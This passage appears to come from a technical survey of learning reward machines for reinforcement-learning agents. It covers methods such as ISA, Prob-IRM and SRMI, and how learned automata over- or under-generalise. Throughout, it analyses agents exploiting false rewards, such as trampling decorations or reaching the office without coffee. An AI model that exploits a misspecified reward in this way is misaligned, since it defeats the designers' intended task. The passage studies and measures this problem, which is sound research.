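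Even when the task remains possible, the order that the machine accepts may be more dangerous than the one it rejects. Suppose a busy corridor separates the mail from the coffee, and each crossing carries a 5% risk of a collision. The direct route crosses the corridor once, but the chain that ignores early mail requires three crossings. This raises the risk of at least one collision from 5% to 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, even though the machine never rewards an invalid delivery.

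An agent also has little reason to try an ordering that its machine doesn't reward, so the error may persist. Withholding reward from other orderings is a sensible default if the demonstrated ordering will remain possible and any extra steps are harmless. The traces alone don't show whether either condition holds.

### Showing the learner more orderings

The most direct remedy is to include other orderings in the data. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues tested ISA on office tasks that include delivering coffee and mail in any order. The smallest automaton for this task has four progress states, an accepting state and a rejecting state. ISA's random layouts let the agents collect either item first, and the agents eventually earned about as much reward as those with a handwritten automaton. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues add that a designer could choose the layouts instead. In a gridworld without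 dead ends, one layout for each route to the accepting state would be enough.

Some of the agents also received extra reward for getting closer to the accepting state, which could mislead them even when the automaton was correct. One version measured distance by the shortest path through the automaton. In the coffee task, that path is a single transition that requires coffee and the office to be in the same cell. When they are in different cells, the agent has to fetch the coffee first, and it receives a negative reward for doing so. Agents learned faster on the coffee task and the coffee-and-mail task when distance was measured by the longest path instead.

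The learner needs to observe more orderings as the number of subgoals grows. Suppose it already assigns histories with the same completed subgoals to the same state. With five subgoals, there are ten ways to have completed two of them, and each leaves three choices for the next. This stage alone therefore has 30 transitions, and each ordering includes only one of them, so the learner needs at least 30 of the 120 possible orderings to observe every transition.

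This number can fall to two if the designer knows that any rule about order has the form "a before b". A success in which b comes first disproves that rule, so if the agent succeeds with one ordering and then with its exact reverse, the two traces rule out every such rule, however many subgoals there are. The learner still needs unrewarded traces to establish which subgoals the task requires.

Adding orderings can also produce a machine that rewards invalid ways of doing the task. The successes "coffee, mail, office" and "mail, coffee, office", together with the unrewarded office visits, still fit a machine with three progress states. This machine counts pick-ups without distinguishing them, so it rewards an agent that collects the mail twice and then visits the office. If the mail is at 2 but the coffee is now at −3, the agent can step off the mail cell, step back on, and reach the office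 without coffee in ten moves total, while a real delivery takes 14. The unrewarded trace "mail, mail, office" would rule this machine out.

### Building a machine from every plan

If the designer can list the high-level actions, along with each one's preconditions and effects, a planning program can find the valid orderings without any demonstrations. A sequential plan puts the actions in one fixed order, while a partial-order plan states only which actions must come before which others. For coffee and mail, a partial-order plan would require both pick-ups before the delivery but allow them in either order.

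Varricchione and colleagues compute all the partial-order plans for a goal and combine them into a maximally permissive reward machine. In their crafting world, an agent can build a bridge from wood and iron at a factory, or from wood and grass at a toolshed. It can collect each pair of materials in either order, which makes four sequences. The machine has a state for every unfinished history that some plan allows. It advances when an event continues such a history, and otherwise stays in the same state. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 0, and every other transition gives −1.

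They prove that the best policy for the maximally permissive machine does at least as well as the best policy for a machine built from any one partial-order plan. That policy in turn does at least as well as the best policy for one of the plan's fixed sequences, because adding permitted orderings never removes an available policy. The maximally permissive machine also leads to the best policy for the task itself if the planning description is adequate, meaning that a policy that reaches the goal in the fewest actions passes through the events of some plan in an order the plan allows.

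The experiments used three tasks (build a bridge, collect gold, and collect either gold or a gem), with ten maps of 41 by 41 cells for each. Each agent trained for 10 million steps. Agents with maximally permissive machines earned the most reward on all three tasks, followed by agents with a single partial-order plan and then those with a single sequence. Illanes and colleagues had reported in 2019 that partial-order plans outperformed sequential ones.

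One map for the gold-or-gem task shows how different the costs of a narrow machine can be.

| Plans in the machine | Result |
|---|---|
| All plans | finished in 60 steps |
| Gem only | finished in 60 steps |
| Gold by the rope bridge | finished in 63 steps |
| Gold by the iron bridge | had not learned to finish after 10 million training steps |

Choosing the rope bridge adds only three steps, but the agent that had to use the iron bridge never completed the task. However, agents given the extra freedom of the maximally permissive machine took longer to settle on a policy on every task, most noticeably on the gold-or-gem task. A machine that rejects valid alternatives may therefore be useful if training time is short and the ordering it accepts is good.

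Maximally permissive machines can also become very large, because their states depend on the order of past events. "Coffee, then mail" and "mail, then coffee" lead to different states even though the agent has the same task left. If a task requires two pick-ups in any order and then a delivery, the machine has five unfinished states when four would be enough. With five pick-ups, it has 326 instead of 32.

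The method also depends on the designer's description of the environment, since generating every plan removes errors about order only to the extent that the rest of the description is correct. If the description leaves out grass, the planner won't find the rope bridge. If it leaves out decorations, the machine won't change state when the agent breaks one and will still reward the delivery.

### Keeping a list of what remains

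Levina and colleagues reduce the duplication by giving each state an agenda, the set of subtasks the agent still has to do. They merge states that have the same agenda, the same current objective and the same distance from the start of the machine. In a further version, which they call a coupled reward machine, the agent learns a separate policy for each subtask. It chooses the next subtask by estimating how many steps would remain to the goal under each option. The number of policies grows linearly with the number of subtasks, but the table of estimates can still become large.

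They tested this on 10-by-10 grids with two to eight boxes to deliver in any order. Agents with coupled machines learned optimal policies for both two and eight boxes, whereas ordinary reward machines ran out of memory with more than five. In a simulated running task with four positions to reach in any order, only the agents with coupled machines succeeded. However, letting the agent choose the order was not enough to produce the best result. In another environment, agents settled on worse solutions when Levina and colleagues gave a fixed reward for each subtask and ignored the total length of the episode. Finishing one subtask as fast as possible can leave the agent badly placed for the next.

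Levina and colleagues specify in advance which subtasks can be done in any order. Inferring this from traces is harder because the learner must consider far more possible transitions. *FORM* (2025) gives a formula for learners that, like ISA, infer machines as logical rules. With one guard for each pair of states, a machine with n states has (n − 2)(n − 1) possible transitions. Each transition has two possible conditions per event, because a guard can require the event to be true or false. For a task with five subgoals that can be done in any order, plus events for the office and decorations, a chain that allows only one order has eight states, 42 possible transitions and 588 possible conditions. A machine that allows every order has 34 states, 1,056 possible transitions and 14,784 possible conditions.

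*FORM* instead uses first-order logic, in which a single guard can express a condition such as "the agent has visited all the yellow checkpoints". One state can then cover every ordering of any number of checkpoints, but Levina and colleagues point out that this state gives the agent no guidance on which checkpoint to visit next.

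## When an agent's own behaviour reveals the error

Experience can correct a learned machine only if the agent runs into the machine's errors. If the machine leaves out decorations, for example, the agent will soon trample one, earn nothing for the delivery, and give the learner a counterexample. But an agent whose machine rewards only "coffee, mail, office" has no reason to fetch the mail before the coffee, so experience may never correct that error.

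### Errors the agent seeks out and errors it avoids

Suppose the environment still pays the intended reward, and π̂ is the best policy on the learned machine. Suppose also that the machine's output matches the real reward on every trace that π̂ produces, so the learner gets no counterexample from it. Then J(π̂) = Ĵ(π̂). If some other policy π* is really better, we have

J(π*) > J(π̂) = Ĵ(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π*),

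where the last step holds because no policy beats π̂ on the learned machine. So the machine pays π* less than it deserves. Once a fully trained agent stops producing contradictions, the only errors that still cost it anything are those that withhold reward. False rewards may remain in the machine, but only on sequences the agent never produces.

Two offices from the first section show the difference. The eight-step delivery route crosses a decoration in one and passes harmlessly through the mail cell in the other. Both offices also have a clean twelve-step detour.

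| Learned machine | Route the trained agent takes | Machine's reward | Real reward | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ignores decorations | eight steps, over the decoration | 1 | 0 | at the first delivery |
| rejects mail | twelve steps, around the mail | 1 | 1 | only through exploration |

The claim that exploitation corrects itself therefore holds for false rewards, as long as the true reward keeps arriving. Even then, the learner finds out about the decoration only after the agent has broken it, and it may need a separate breakage for each stage of the task.

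### How long exploration takes

An agent finds a withheld reward only by acting against its own estimates. An agent with four actions and ε = 0.1 takes any particular disfavoured action with probability 0.025. If the contradicting trace needs three such moves in a row, the agent has a 0.025³, or 1 in 64,000, chance of producing it each time it reaches the starting point.

The number of attempts needed varies widely around the average of 64,000. After that many attempts, there is still a 37% chance that the agent hasn't made the three moves, and the designer would have to allow about 192,000 to be 95% sure that it will. With one attempt per episode, the agent has about a 14% chance of finding the error in 10,000 episodes.

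Three exploratory moves may also be too few. If the machine treats the detour as lost progress, the agent's estimates will favour turning back and starting again, so every further step towards the office will also have to be exploratory.

Exploring more would help. With ε = 0.4, each disfavoured action has a probability of 0.1, and the agent needs only 1,000 attempts on average to make the three moves. However, its chance of completing an eight-step route without a stray move drops from 54% to 6%. In an office full of decorations, many of those stray moves would break something.

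How often a contradiction occurs also depends on the feedback the environment gives. ISA receives a signal after every step showing whether the episode has ended. If its automaton treats mail as a failure, a single step into the mail cell contradicts it, because the episode continues. That requires one exploratory move, which takes 40 attempts on average. If the automaton instead ignores mail collected too early, it is contradicted only when the agent completes a delivery in the unrewarded order.

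### When no contradiction can arrive

Correcting a learned automaton requires a true signal to compare it with, but that signal doesn't have to be the reward. ISA trains its agent on rewards from the automaton and corrects the automaton using true reports of success and failure. If the designer removes those reports too, the agent can trample decorations any number of times without revealing that the automaton ignores them.

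The true signal may also omit the same constraint as the machine. Suppose the environment rewards the agent when a sensor in the office detects a cup of coffee. The sensor can't detect broken decorations, so the environment rewards the trampling route, as the decoration-blind machine predicts. A human supervisor can make the same mistake. Parac and colleagues assume that their learner always knows with certainty how an episode ended. They consider this reasonable if a person can accurately judge whether the task is complete, but a person who sees only the delivered cup can't judge that.

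This case is worse than having no signal, because the agent's behaviour adds evidence for the error. Every trampled delivery is recorded as a success. If the designer later installs a camera and the same sequence starts to count as a failure, the data will contain two outcomes for one sequence. No automaton can fit both, so if the learner must fit every trace, someone has to find and remove the old successes.

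Short episodes can also hide an error. Suppose a machine wrongly rewards every coffee delivery instead of only the first. The first delivery takes eight steps and each later one takes another 16. If training episodes last 20 steps, the agent never completes a second delivery, and the machine looks correct. In a 100-step episode, the agent could make six deliveries and collect six rewards, five of them false. The extra trips only waste time, unless they keep the agent from earning a real reward, such as one for delivering mail.

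### Machines that move to a new environment

Some errors affect only sequences that the training environment can't produce. The convergence guarantee that Xu and colleagues prove doesn't rule out these errors, because machines that differ only on such sequences all lead to an optimal policy in that environment.

A new environment can turn such a difference into an exploitable error. Suppose the agent can reach the office only by passing a coffee machine, and the smallest fitting automaton requires only an office visit. The shortest valid delivery takes eight steps and is worth 0.478. If the building then gets a second door that lets the agent reach the office in four steps without coffee, the new route is worth 0.729 under the learned automaton.

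The result depends on how the designer uses the automaton. An agent that keeps its old policy will still walk past the coffee machine, at least from its usual starting point. An agent retrained with the old automaton will find the new door and arrive without coffee. If the environment still reports the true outcome, the agent's first few visits will correct the automaton. But if the designer reused the automaton because nobody in the new building could supply a reward, the agent will keep arriving without coffee.

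How the learner fills blank entries matters here too. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, the learner first builds a tree with a separate state for every recorded history, then merges pairs of states as long as the result still fits the traces. When no more merges are possible, it sends every missing transition to a sink state whose output is "fixed but arbitrary". If that output were 1, an agent that reached the sink would earn 1 on every later step. With γ = 0.9 and no end to the episode, those rewards would be worth 10, about 21 times as much as the eight-step delivery. A contradiction would quickly expose the sink in training, but only if some attainable sequence led there. An output of 0 avoids the false reward, but valid sequences that end up in the sink then go unrewarded.

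One way to catch such errors in advance is to search for sequences that the machine accepts but the environment can't produce, and add them to the data as negative examples. Parac and colleagues describe a method by Hasanbeig and colleagues that does this for sequences up to a chosen length and repeats the learning until no such sequences remain, but they note that the length is difficult to choose. In the office with one door, the method would add "office" as a negative example, which would force the learner to include the coffee.

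However, an impossible sequence isn't necessarily wrong. If the layout forces the agent to pass the coffee before the mail, then "mail, coffee, office" is impossible too. Treating it as a failure would teach the learner to reject a valid order, and the error would appear when somebody moved the mail. A designer who knows the task could classify both sequences correctly without building a new door, but the learner can't tell them apart from the environment alone.

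Noisy sensors can accidentally help reveal the error. Parac and colleagues point out that false detections may break the link between two events that always occur in the same order. If the office sensor fires before the agent has reached the coffee machine, the learner gets an unfinished trace that contains "office", which contradicts the automaton that requires only the office.

### How Prob-IRM learns from repetitive traces

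An agent that exploits a machine also narrows the learner's data. Once the agent settles on a good route, nearly every new trace follows it, so failures and other routes become rare. This does little harm to a learner that must fit every stored trace, but it is a serious problem for Parac and colleagues' Prob-IRM, which allows the learner to leave some traces unexplained.

Prob-IRM works as follows:

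1. At each step, the sensors give a probability for every event, and the method updates the probability of each machine state. The agent's reward is the increase in the probability of the accepting state minus the increase in the probability of the rejecting state. Some extra reward for progress speeds up learning.
2. The episode ends when the environment reports success or failure, when the accepting and rejecting states together reach a probability of 0.5, or when time runs out.
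3. The method draws ten possible event sequences from the episode's probabilities. It compresses them and adds prefixes of the successful and failed ones as incomplete examples, which limits over-generalisation.
4. It generates further examples from the current machine.
5. If the machine's predictions have been poor on average, the method learns a new machine of up to ten states. It adopts this machine only if it scores better on the examples than the old one, and the agent then starts learning its policy again.

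The agent therefore trains entirely on the machine's rewards, and the true reports of how episodes ended provide the corrections. An earlier version, in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024), used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for everything else. The 2026 version also uses −1 for failure, so a machine that wrongly treats mail as a failure gives the agent an even stronger reason to avoid the mail.

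The fourth step addresses repetitive traces by having Prob-IRM list every path through the machine to the accepting and rejecting states. It then takes every subsequence of guards from each path and converts each guard to the smallest label that satisfies it. The intended coffee machine yields six traces. "Coffee, office" and a single label with both events are successes, "decoration" and "coffee, decoration" are failures, and "coffee" and "office" alone are incomplete. These examples preserve the rule about decorations even if the agent has stopped breaking any.

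However, if the current machine requires only an office visit, the same step generates "office" as a success. Prob-IRM gives generated examples a quarter of the weight of observed ones, so real office visits without coffee can outweigh the false success. But if the agent always carries coffee, the observed traces contain few such visits.

### How much contradiction it takes

In JIRP and ISA, one contradicting trace is enough to trigger relearning. Prob-IRM can't rely on a single trace, because a sensor may have misread an event. It measures the error of each episode by cross-entropy, which in this case is

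error = −ln p,

where p is the probability that the machine gave to the outcome the environment reported. The error is 0 when the machine was certain and right, and it grows without limit as p approaches 0. Prob-IRM relearns when the average error since the last relearning exceeds a threshold, which Parac and colleagues set at 0.6. There is also a minimum number of episodes between attempts.

Suppose a machine gives the true outcome a probability of only 0.01 in some episodes and predicts the rest perfectly. Each bad episode has an error of 4.6, so the average error passes 0.6 when about one episode in eight is bad. An agent that exploits a false reward will contradict the machine in most episodes, which is well above that rate, but a valid alternative that the agent tries once in 64,000 attempts is too rare to reach it. Averaging protects the learner from sensor errors, but it also makes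 the learner even less likely to correct withheld rewards.

A lower threshold would let rarer contradictions trigger relearning. Parac and colleagues tested values from 0, which triggers relearning at every opportunity, to 2, on the task of collecting coffee and mail in either order. Performance hardly changed, which they attribute to the requirement that a new machine score better than the old one. The threshold is apparently not the main obstacle, at least on this task. Relearning still helps only if the data contain enough examples of the rare route to affect the score.

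### What the experiments found

Parac and colleagues tested Prob-IRM on three office tasks and on three tasks in a simulated pool, where the agent had to touch moving coloured balls in a given order. In the main tests, the sensors for the first relevant events were 100%, 90% or 80% accurate. Agents with learned machines generally earned about as much reward as agents with handwritten ones, but took longer because they had to learn the machine first. The main exception was the task of visiting A, B, C and D when the sensors were 80% accurate, where one difficult set of maps lowered the average.

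ISA did well on most tasks with perfect sensors and much worse with noisy ones. On the task with four balls, it failed even with perfect sensors. ISA received all the conflicting traces from a round of training at once, and Parac and colleagues believe this made the learning problem too large to solve in time. An agent that exploits an error can produce many counterexamples, but having more of them doesn't necessarily help.

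Further tests changed one part of Prob-IRM at a time:

- **Examples from the current machine.** Adding these made learning much faster on the four-ball task with 80% accuracy. This supports the idea that repetitive traces are a problem, but Parac and colleagues report it for one task and measure the agent's reward, not the correctness of the machine.
- **Balancing the outcomes.** Prob-IRM gives rare outcomes more weight. Without this, the first machines for the coffee task contained only the rule about decorations, since an untrained agent fails far more often than it succeeds. As the agent learned to avoid decorations, its traces became more informative. Here, exploiting an incomplete machine did improve the data.
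- **Longer tasks.** With 80% accuracy, agents learned to visit up to three places in order. Results were worse with four places and much worse with five, because fewer and fewer successful episodes had no sensor errors.

In a test with several noisy sensors, the learned machine surprisingly outperformed the handwritten one on the coffee task. The handwritten machine moves straight from Start to the accepting state if coffee and office seem to occur together. When both sensors are noisy, a little probability moves along this transition at every step, until the episode ends too soon. Probability moved to the accepting state more slowly in the learned machine. So when events are uncertain, a machine that describes the task correctly is not always the best one to train on.

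The agent's own behaviour can also influence these probabilities. Prob-IRM treats every reading as new evidence, even when the agent stays in the same cell. In an example from Parac and colleagues, an agent that stands still after a coffee reading raises the probability of Carrying from 0.65 to 0.96 in two more steps, although it has learned nothing new.

In principle, an agent could exploit a faulty sensor by reading it repeatedly. Suppose the agent is certainly carrying coffee and finds an empty cell where the sensor always falsely detects an office. If the sensor is assumed to be 99% accurate and one of the 108 cells is an office, each detection implies a 0.48 probability that the agent is in an office. After two readings, the machine's accepting state has a probability of 0.73, so the agent has collected a reward of 0.73 without making a delivery. The environment's report would contradict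 the machine, but learning a new machine wouldn't repair the sensor. Parac and colleagues saw little practical effect from repeated readings in their experiments.

### Contradictions that never lead to the right machine

Even a steady supply of counterexamples may not be enough if the learner can ignore them. Parac and colleagues demonstrate this using a corridor with A at the left end and B at the right, where reaching either completes the task. They give the examples a total penalty of 10, which the learner divides in proportion to how often each occurs, and every transition in the machine carries a penalty of 6.

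The first episode reaches A, so the learner adds a transition for A. When an episode reaches B, the penalty for ignoring each example is 5. Adding a transition for B would incur a penalty of 6, so the learner ignores B. The agent's next visit to A agrees with the machine, so nothing changes. Its next visit to B adds a second trace for B, which raises the penalty for ignoring B to about 7, so the learner switches to a machine that accepts only B. If the agent keeps alternating between A and B, the learner switches back and forth between the two machines forever.

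With these weights, the learner never selects the correct machine, however much experience the agent gathers. The correct machine's two transitions carry a total penalty of 12, whereas a machine with one transition has a penalty of 6 plus at most 5 for the less frequent example, or at most 11 in total.

Parac and colleagues consider endless switching unlikely in practice. Each switch needs more new traces than the last, and by the hundredth machine the agent would have to produce about 500 million between switches. They add that trained agents tend to repeat a narrow set of routes, which keeps the proportions stable. That would stop the switching without fixing the machine, because an agent that trains on the A-only machine will go left almost every time, and the learner will settle on a machine that still rejects B.

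A larger penalty budget would solve this problem if the agent reached B often enough. With a total of 3,200, the default in the main experiments, ignoring B would incur a larger penalty than a transition would once B made up about one trace in 530. In the tests on coffee and mail, budgets of 100 and 200 produced machines that were too simple to solve the task reliably. Higher budgets worked better, but their results varied more.

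### Noisy rewards and false counterexamples

When the real rewards are random, a difference between the machine's reward and the real one no longer proves that the machine is wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* illustrates the problem with a mining task, in which the agent must find equipment, collect gold or platinum, and sell it at a market while avoiding traps. In the conference version, one ore sells for between 0.8 and 1.2 and the other for between 0.9 and 1.3, with every price in each range equally likely.

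A machine that outputs 1 for a sale will almost never match the price exactly, so practically every sale looks like a counterexample. If the agent produces the same labels twice and gets two different prices, no ordinary reward machine can fit both traces. If the labels differ slightly, a machine can fit both, but only by treating that accidental difference as part of the task.

Suppose one sale earns 0.85, and another, with an extra empty step before the ore, earns 1.15. The learner can fit these traces by adding states that record the empty step. More sales of different lengths may need more states, so the machine keeps growing. The agent can also exploit the false pattern. With γ = 0.9, waiting a step appears to be worth 0.9 × 1.15 = 1.035 instead of 0.85, so the agent waits. The real average price is 1 either way, so the delay reduces the sale's expected value from 1 to 0.9.

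The simplest remedy is repeated sampling. When the learner finds a counterexample, it pauses training and has the agent repeat the same trajectory until there are enough rewards to average. It combines averages that are close together and passes the results to the JIRP learner, which can then treat them as exact. In the mining experiment, each counterexample required 20 repetitions. The standard deviation is 0.115 for a single price between 0.8 and 1.2 but only 0.026 for an average of 20, which is small enough to tell the two ores apart in most cases because their average prices differ by 0.1.

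The method works only if the agent can repeat a trajectory on demand. In a second experiment, the agent planted, watered, harvested and sold a crop whose condition changed at random. Exact repetitions were so rare that the method got stuck trying to collect five of them.

SRMI, the method that *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* recommends, needs no repetitions but requires a known limit on how widely the rewards can vary. It sets a tolerance at half the width of the widest reward range, which is 0.2 in the mining task. A trace counts as a counterexample only if one of its rewards differs from the machine's expected reward by more than the tolerance. Once SRMI finds a machine that fits within the tolerance, it sets each transition's expected reward to the midpoint between the highest and lowest rewards recorded for it.

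Over ten runs per task, SRMI learned an optimal policy for both mining and farming, and it learned mining faster than repeated sampling did. JIRP ran out of time on both tasks because it kept inferring larger machines. When the rewards had no noise, all three methods performed equally well, so the tolerance didn't slow SRMI down.

However, a tolerance can also hide a real error. SRMI's guarantee requires that any two reward ranges that fit together inside an interval twice as wide as the tolerance have the same average. The two ores meet this condition because their combined range, 0.8 to 1.3, is too wide to fit inside an interval of width 0.4. Suppose instead that a clean coffee delivery gives a reward between 0.8 and 1.2, and one that breaks a decoration gives between 0.8 and 0.9. A machine that ignores decorations and predicts a reward of 1 for every delivery is never off by more than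 0.2, so no trace contradicts it.

If trampling a decoration lets the agent deliver on the eighth step instead of the ninth, the agent will do it. Under the machine, this route is worth 0.478 and the clean one 0.430, but their real values are 0.407 and 0.430. The agent loses about 6%, and it can repeat the mistake indefinitely without producing a counterexample. A larger penalty would be easier to detect. If breaking a decoration reduced the reward to 0, the reward from the first such delivery would fall well outside the tolerance.

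## How over- and under-generalisation are measured

A counterexample shows that a learned machine is wrong about one sequence, but not how much else it gets wrong. A lack of counterexamples doesn't prove that the machine is right. On benchmark tasks, researchers usually have the intended machine, so they can compare the two directly. They can also train an agent on the learned machine and measure how much reward the agent's behaviour earns under the intended one. A learned machine can do very well in the direct comparison and still produce an agent that earns no reward under the intended machine.

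### Precision and recall

The usual measures for comparing machines come from information retrieval. As before, let W be the set of sequences that the intended machine pays for, and Ŵ the set that the learned machine pays for. Then

precision = |W ∩ Ŵ| / |Ŵ| and recall = |W ∩ Ŵ| / |W|.

Precision is the fraction of sequences rewarded by the learned machine that the true task also rewards, so it falls below 1 when the machine over-generalises. Recall is the fraction of sequences rewarded by the true task that the learned machine also rewards, so it falls below 1 when the machine under-generalises.

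In the task of collecting coffee and mail in either order, there are four possible sequences of two pick-ups followed by an office visit, and two of them deserve a reward. Over these four sequences, a machine that accepts only "coffee, mail, office" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5. A machine that counts pick-ups without distinguishing them accepts all four, so its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 1.

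Researchers often combine the two numbers in the F-measure, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Both of these machines have an F-measure of 0.67. An agent trained on the pick-up counter could earn reward by collecting the mail twice and leaving the coffee behind, while one trained on the other machine could earn reward only by making a valid delivery. The F-measure does not reflect this difference, so it is a poor guide to exploitation.

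### The score depends on the sample

Both sets are usually infinite, because a machine with loops can accept sequences of any length. A researcher therefore has to choose a finite sample, and this choice can greatly change the score.

Suppose the only events are coffee (c) and office (o), and a sequence succeeds if it contains a c somewhere before an o. The learned machine ignores the coffee and accepts any sequence with an o. There are 2ⁿ sequences of length n. The intended machine rejects the n + 1 of them in which every o comes before every c, while the learned machine rejects only the one that consists entirely of c's. Every sequence that the intended machine accepts contains an o, so recall is always 1. Precision at length n is

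(2ⁿ − n − 1) / (2ⁿ − 1).

| Length | Accepted by the intended machine | Accepted by the learned machine | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 0.571 |
| 5 | 26 | 31 | 0.839 |
| 10 | 1,013 | 1,023 | 0.990 |
| 20 | 1,048,555 | 1,048,575 | 0.99998 |

Every row describes the same machine with the same error. Precision rises only because a long random sequence almost always has a c before an o.

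An agent doesn't choose its sequences at random. In the earlier two-route office, walking straight to the office was worth 0.729 if no coffee was required, and the coffee route was worth 0.478. An agent trained on this machine takes the direct route every time and earns nothing on the intended machine, even though the machine's precision at length 10 is 0.990. Discounting favours short sequences, and a larger share of this machine's rewards are false when sequences are shorter.

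### Sampling by random walk

Software engineers met the same measurement problem in specification mining, which infers the rules for using a software interface from recordings of programs that use it. *Towards Better Quality Specification Miners* (Lo and Khoo, 2006) describes a framework for testing specification miners. The user supplies a correct automaton with a probability on each transition. The framework walks through it at random to generate training traces, and the miner infers an automaton from them. The framework then generates new traces from both automata. Recall is the fraction of the correct automaton's traces that the mined one accepts, and precision is the fraction of the mined automaton's traces that the correct one accepts.

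Lo and Khoo first tested sk-strings, a miner that merges states whose most probable continuations match, on a model of the X11 windowing library. The mined automaton had a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.666. Removing the two transitions that made the model non-deterministic did not raise precision, which was then 0.610. When they changed the model so that no event appeared on more than one transition, the miner recovered it exactly. They concluded that sk-strings tends to over-generalise.

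They also added faulty traces to the training data for a simpler model and averaged the results of 100 runs at each level. Recall stayed at 1, but precision fell.

| Faulty traces | Precision of sk-strings | Precision with filtering and clustering |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.958 | 0.996 |
| 8% | 0.925 | 0.990 |
| 10% | 0.901 | 0.982 |

The precision sk-strings lost was close to the percentage of faulty traces, which suggests that it learned most of the faults as valid behaviour. A second miner, which filtered out unusual traces and clustered the rest before learning, avoided most of the loss. *QUARK* (2006), a conference paper by the same two researchers, applied a similar framework to three miners.

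These results show that random walks can detect over-generalisation and identify its cause. The scores themselves are less informative because they depend on the walk's probabilities. Suppose we test the coffee example with a walk that chooses c or o with equal probability and stops as soon as the learned machine accepts. Half of the walks begin with o, so precision is 0.5. If the walk chooses c nine times out of ten, precision rises to 0.9. *Adversarial Specification Mining* (2021) still uses random walks to test its miner on 11 reference models of software libraries, and reports precision, recall and the F-measure.

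### Choosing tests from the machine's structure

Walkinshaw and Bogdanov, in *Automated Comparison of State-Based Software Models*, argue that random samples can't represent a machine properly. Random walks favour the parts that are easiest to reach. Random strings have a different problem, since software models usually accept only a tiny fraction of them. They propose using the W-method, a technique for testing whether a program conforms to a model. Each test sequence joins three parts:

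- a route to one of the model's states
- any sequence of up to k + 1 events, where k is the largest number of extra states the other machine might have
- an ending that helps to tell the model's states apart

If both machines are deterministic and have no redundant states, and k is large enough, the test set will show whether they differ.

In the coffee example, the learned machine has two states and the intended one has three, so k is 0. The routes are the empty sequence, c and co. The method adds nothing, c or o to each route, then adds nothing or o to the result, which gives 11 different sequences. The intended machine accepts six of them, and the learned machine accepts the same six plus "o" and "oo". Precision is therefore 0.75, and one of the two false acceptances is the behaviour that an agent would adopt.

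Test sets like this often contain far more invalid sequences than valid ones. In Walkinshaw and Bogdanov's example, a model of a text editor produced 52 tests, of which only seven were valid. The inferred model accepted three of the valid tests and rejected all 45 invalid ones. It classified 92% of the tests correctly, but its recall was only 0.43. A model that rejected every test would have classified 87% of them correctly.

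The balanced classification rate corrects for an imbalance between valid and invalid tests. It is the average of recall, the fraction of valid tests that the model accepts, and specificity, the fraction of invalid tests that it rejects. The inferred model of the text editor scores 0.71, while a model that rejects everything scores 0.5. The average doesn't show whether a model accepts too much or too little, so recall and specificity should be reported with it.

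The guarantee depends on k. The section on teachers described a machine that was correct except for a false reward after "mail, A, mail, B, office". Random tests would almost certainly miss this error. To recognise the sequence, the machine needs at least four more states than the intended one. If k is 4, the test set contains all 32,768 five-event sequences from the start state, including this one. If k is 0, every test that begins in the start state is too short to reveal the error.

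Walkinshaw and Bogdanov can calculate k because they have both machines. A designer who hasn't written down the intended machine has to guess k, the number of extra states that the intended task might need. The tests then come from the learned machine, and the designer judges each sequence. For example, the designer might forgive two broken decorations but not a third, while the learned machine ignores decorations. With k at 0 or 1, no test breaks three decorations, so the designer would approve every answer. Raising k by 1 multiplies the number of middle sequences by roughly the number of possible labels, so a high guess soon produces more sequences than a person can judge.

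When both machines are available, a program can also compare them exactly with a simple search. It runs them side by side and records every pair of states they can reach together, trying the shortest sequences first. The coffee example has at most six pairs. The search finds that "o" is the shortest sequence that wrongly earns a reward, and that no valid sequence goes unrewarded. If the program also tracks the agent's cell, it considers only sequences that can occur in that environment. The shortest error of each kind is more useful to a designer than a percentage, because it shows what to fix.

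Walkinshaw and Bogdanov also compare the structure of the two machines. Their LTSDiff algorithm scores how well the transitions around each pair of states match, uses the best-matching pairs as landmarks, and lists the missing and extra states and transitions. For a machine that ignores decorations, this list should show that the transitions to the reject state are missing. The method needs some adaptation for reward machines, because it scores two states partly by whether the same events can occur in them, and every state of a reward machine has a transition for every label. This part of the score would be the same for every pair unless the method were changed, for example by leaving out self-loops or comparing rewards.

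### Measuring infinite sets by their growth

Another approach avoids sampling by comparing how fast the two sets grow as sequences get longer. It comes from process mining, which infers models of business processes from event logs. In *Monotone Precision and Recall Measures for Comparing Executions and Specifications*, Polyvyanyy, Solti and colleagues (2018) wanted a measure of precision that always falls when a model accepts additional wrong sequences. Earlier work had shown that existing measures lacked this and other basic properties.

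The number of accepted sequences of length n grows roughly like λⁿ, where λ is usually the largest eigenvalue of a matrix that counts transitions between states. In the coffee example, λ is 2 for both machines, since each accepts nearly every long sequence. The ratio of the two growth rates would therefore give a precision of 1, as if the learned machine had no error.

Polyvyanyy and colleagues fix this by adding a new symbol that leads from every accepting state back to the start. They prove that λ then rises whenever a machine accepts a larger set. For the coffee example, the matrices become

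learned: [[1, 1], [1, 2]]

intended: [[1, 1, 0], [0, 1, 1], [1, 0, 2]].

The eigenvalues are 2.618 and 2.466, so precision is 2.466 / 2.618, or about 0.942, and recall is 1.

This measure puts nested errors in the right order and doesn't require choosing a length or probabilities. But its values are hard to interpret, because machines that give an agent no reason to complete a delivery can still score highly. A machine that accepts every sequence, including the empty one, has a precision of 0.822. One that accepts any sequence containing coffee scores 0.942, the same as the machine that accepts any office visit.

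### What the agent loses

Depending on the method and the sample, the same learned machine has a precision anywhere from 0 to almost 1 in these examples. An agent trained on it loses everything. To measure that loss directly, we can calculate the agent's regret on the intended machine:

regret = J(π*) − J(π̂),

where π* is the best policy for the intended machine and π̂ is the agent's policy. In the coffee example, the regret is 0.478 − 0 = 0.478.

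Regret measured from a single training run can be misleading. Suppose two eight-step routes lead to the office, and one crosses a decoration. A learned machine that ignores decorations assigns both routes a value of 0.478. One agent trained with this machine might learn the route that avoids the decoration and have no regret, while another learns the other route and has a regret of 0.478. Worst-case regret is 0.478 for both agents because it assumes that the agent picks the worst of the policies that are optimal for the learned machine.

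Averages over layouts can also hide errors. Suppose a researcher tests this machine in 50 offices. The agent's regret is 0.314 in the five offices where the shortest route crosses a decoration, and zero in the other 45. The average regret is only 0.031, even though the machine fails completely in a tenth of the offices.

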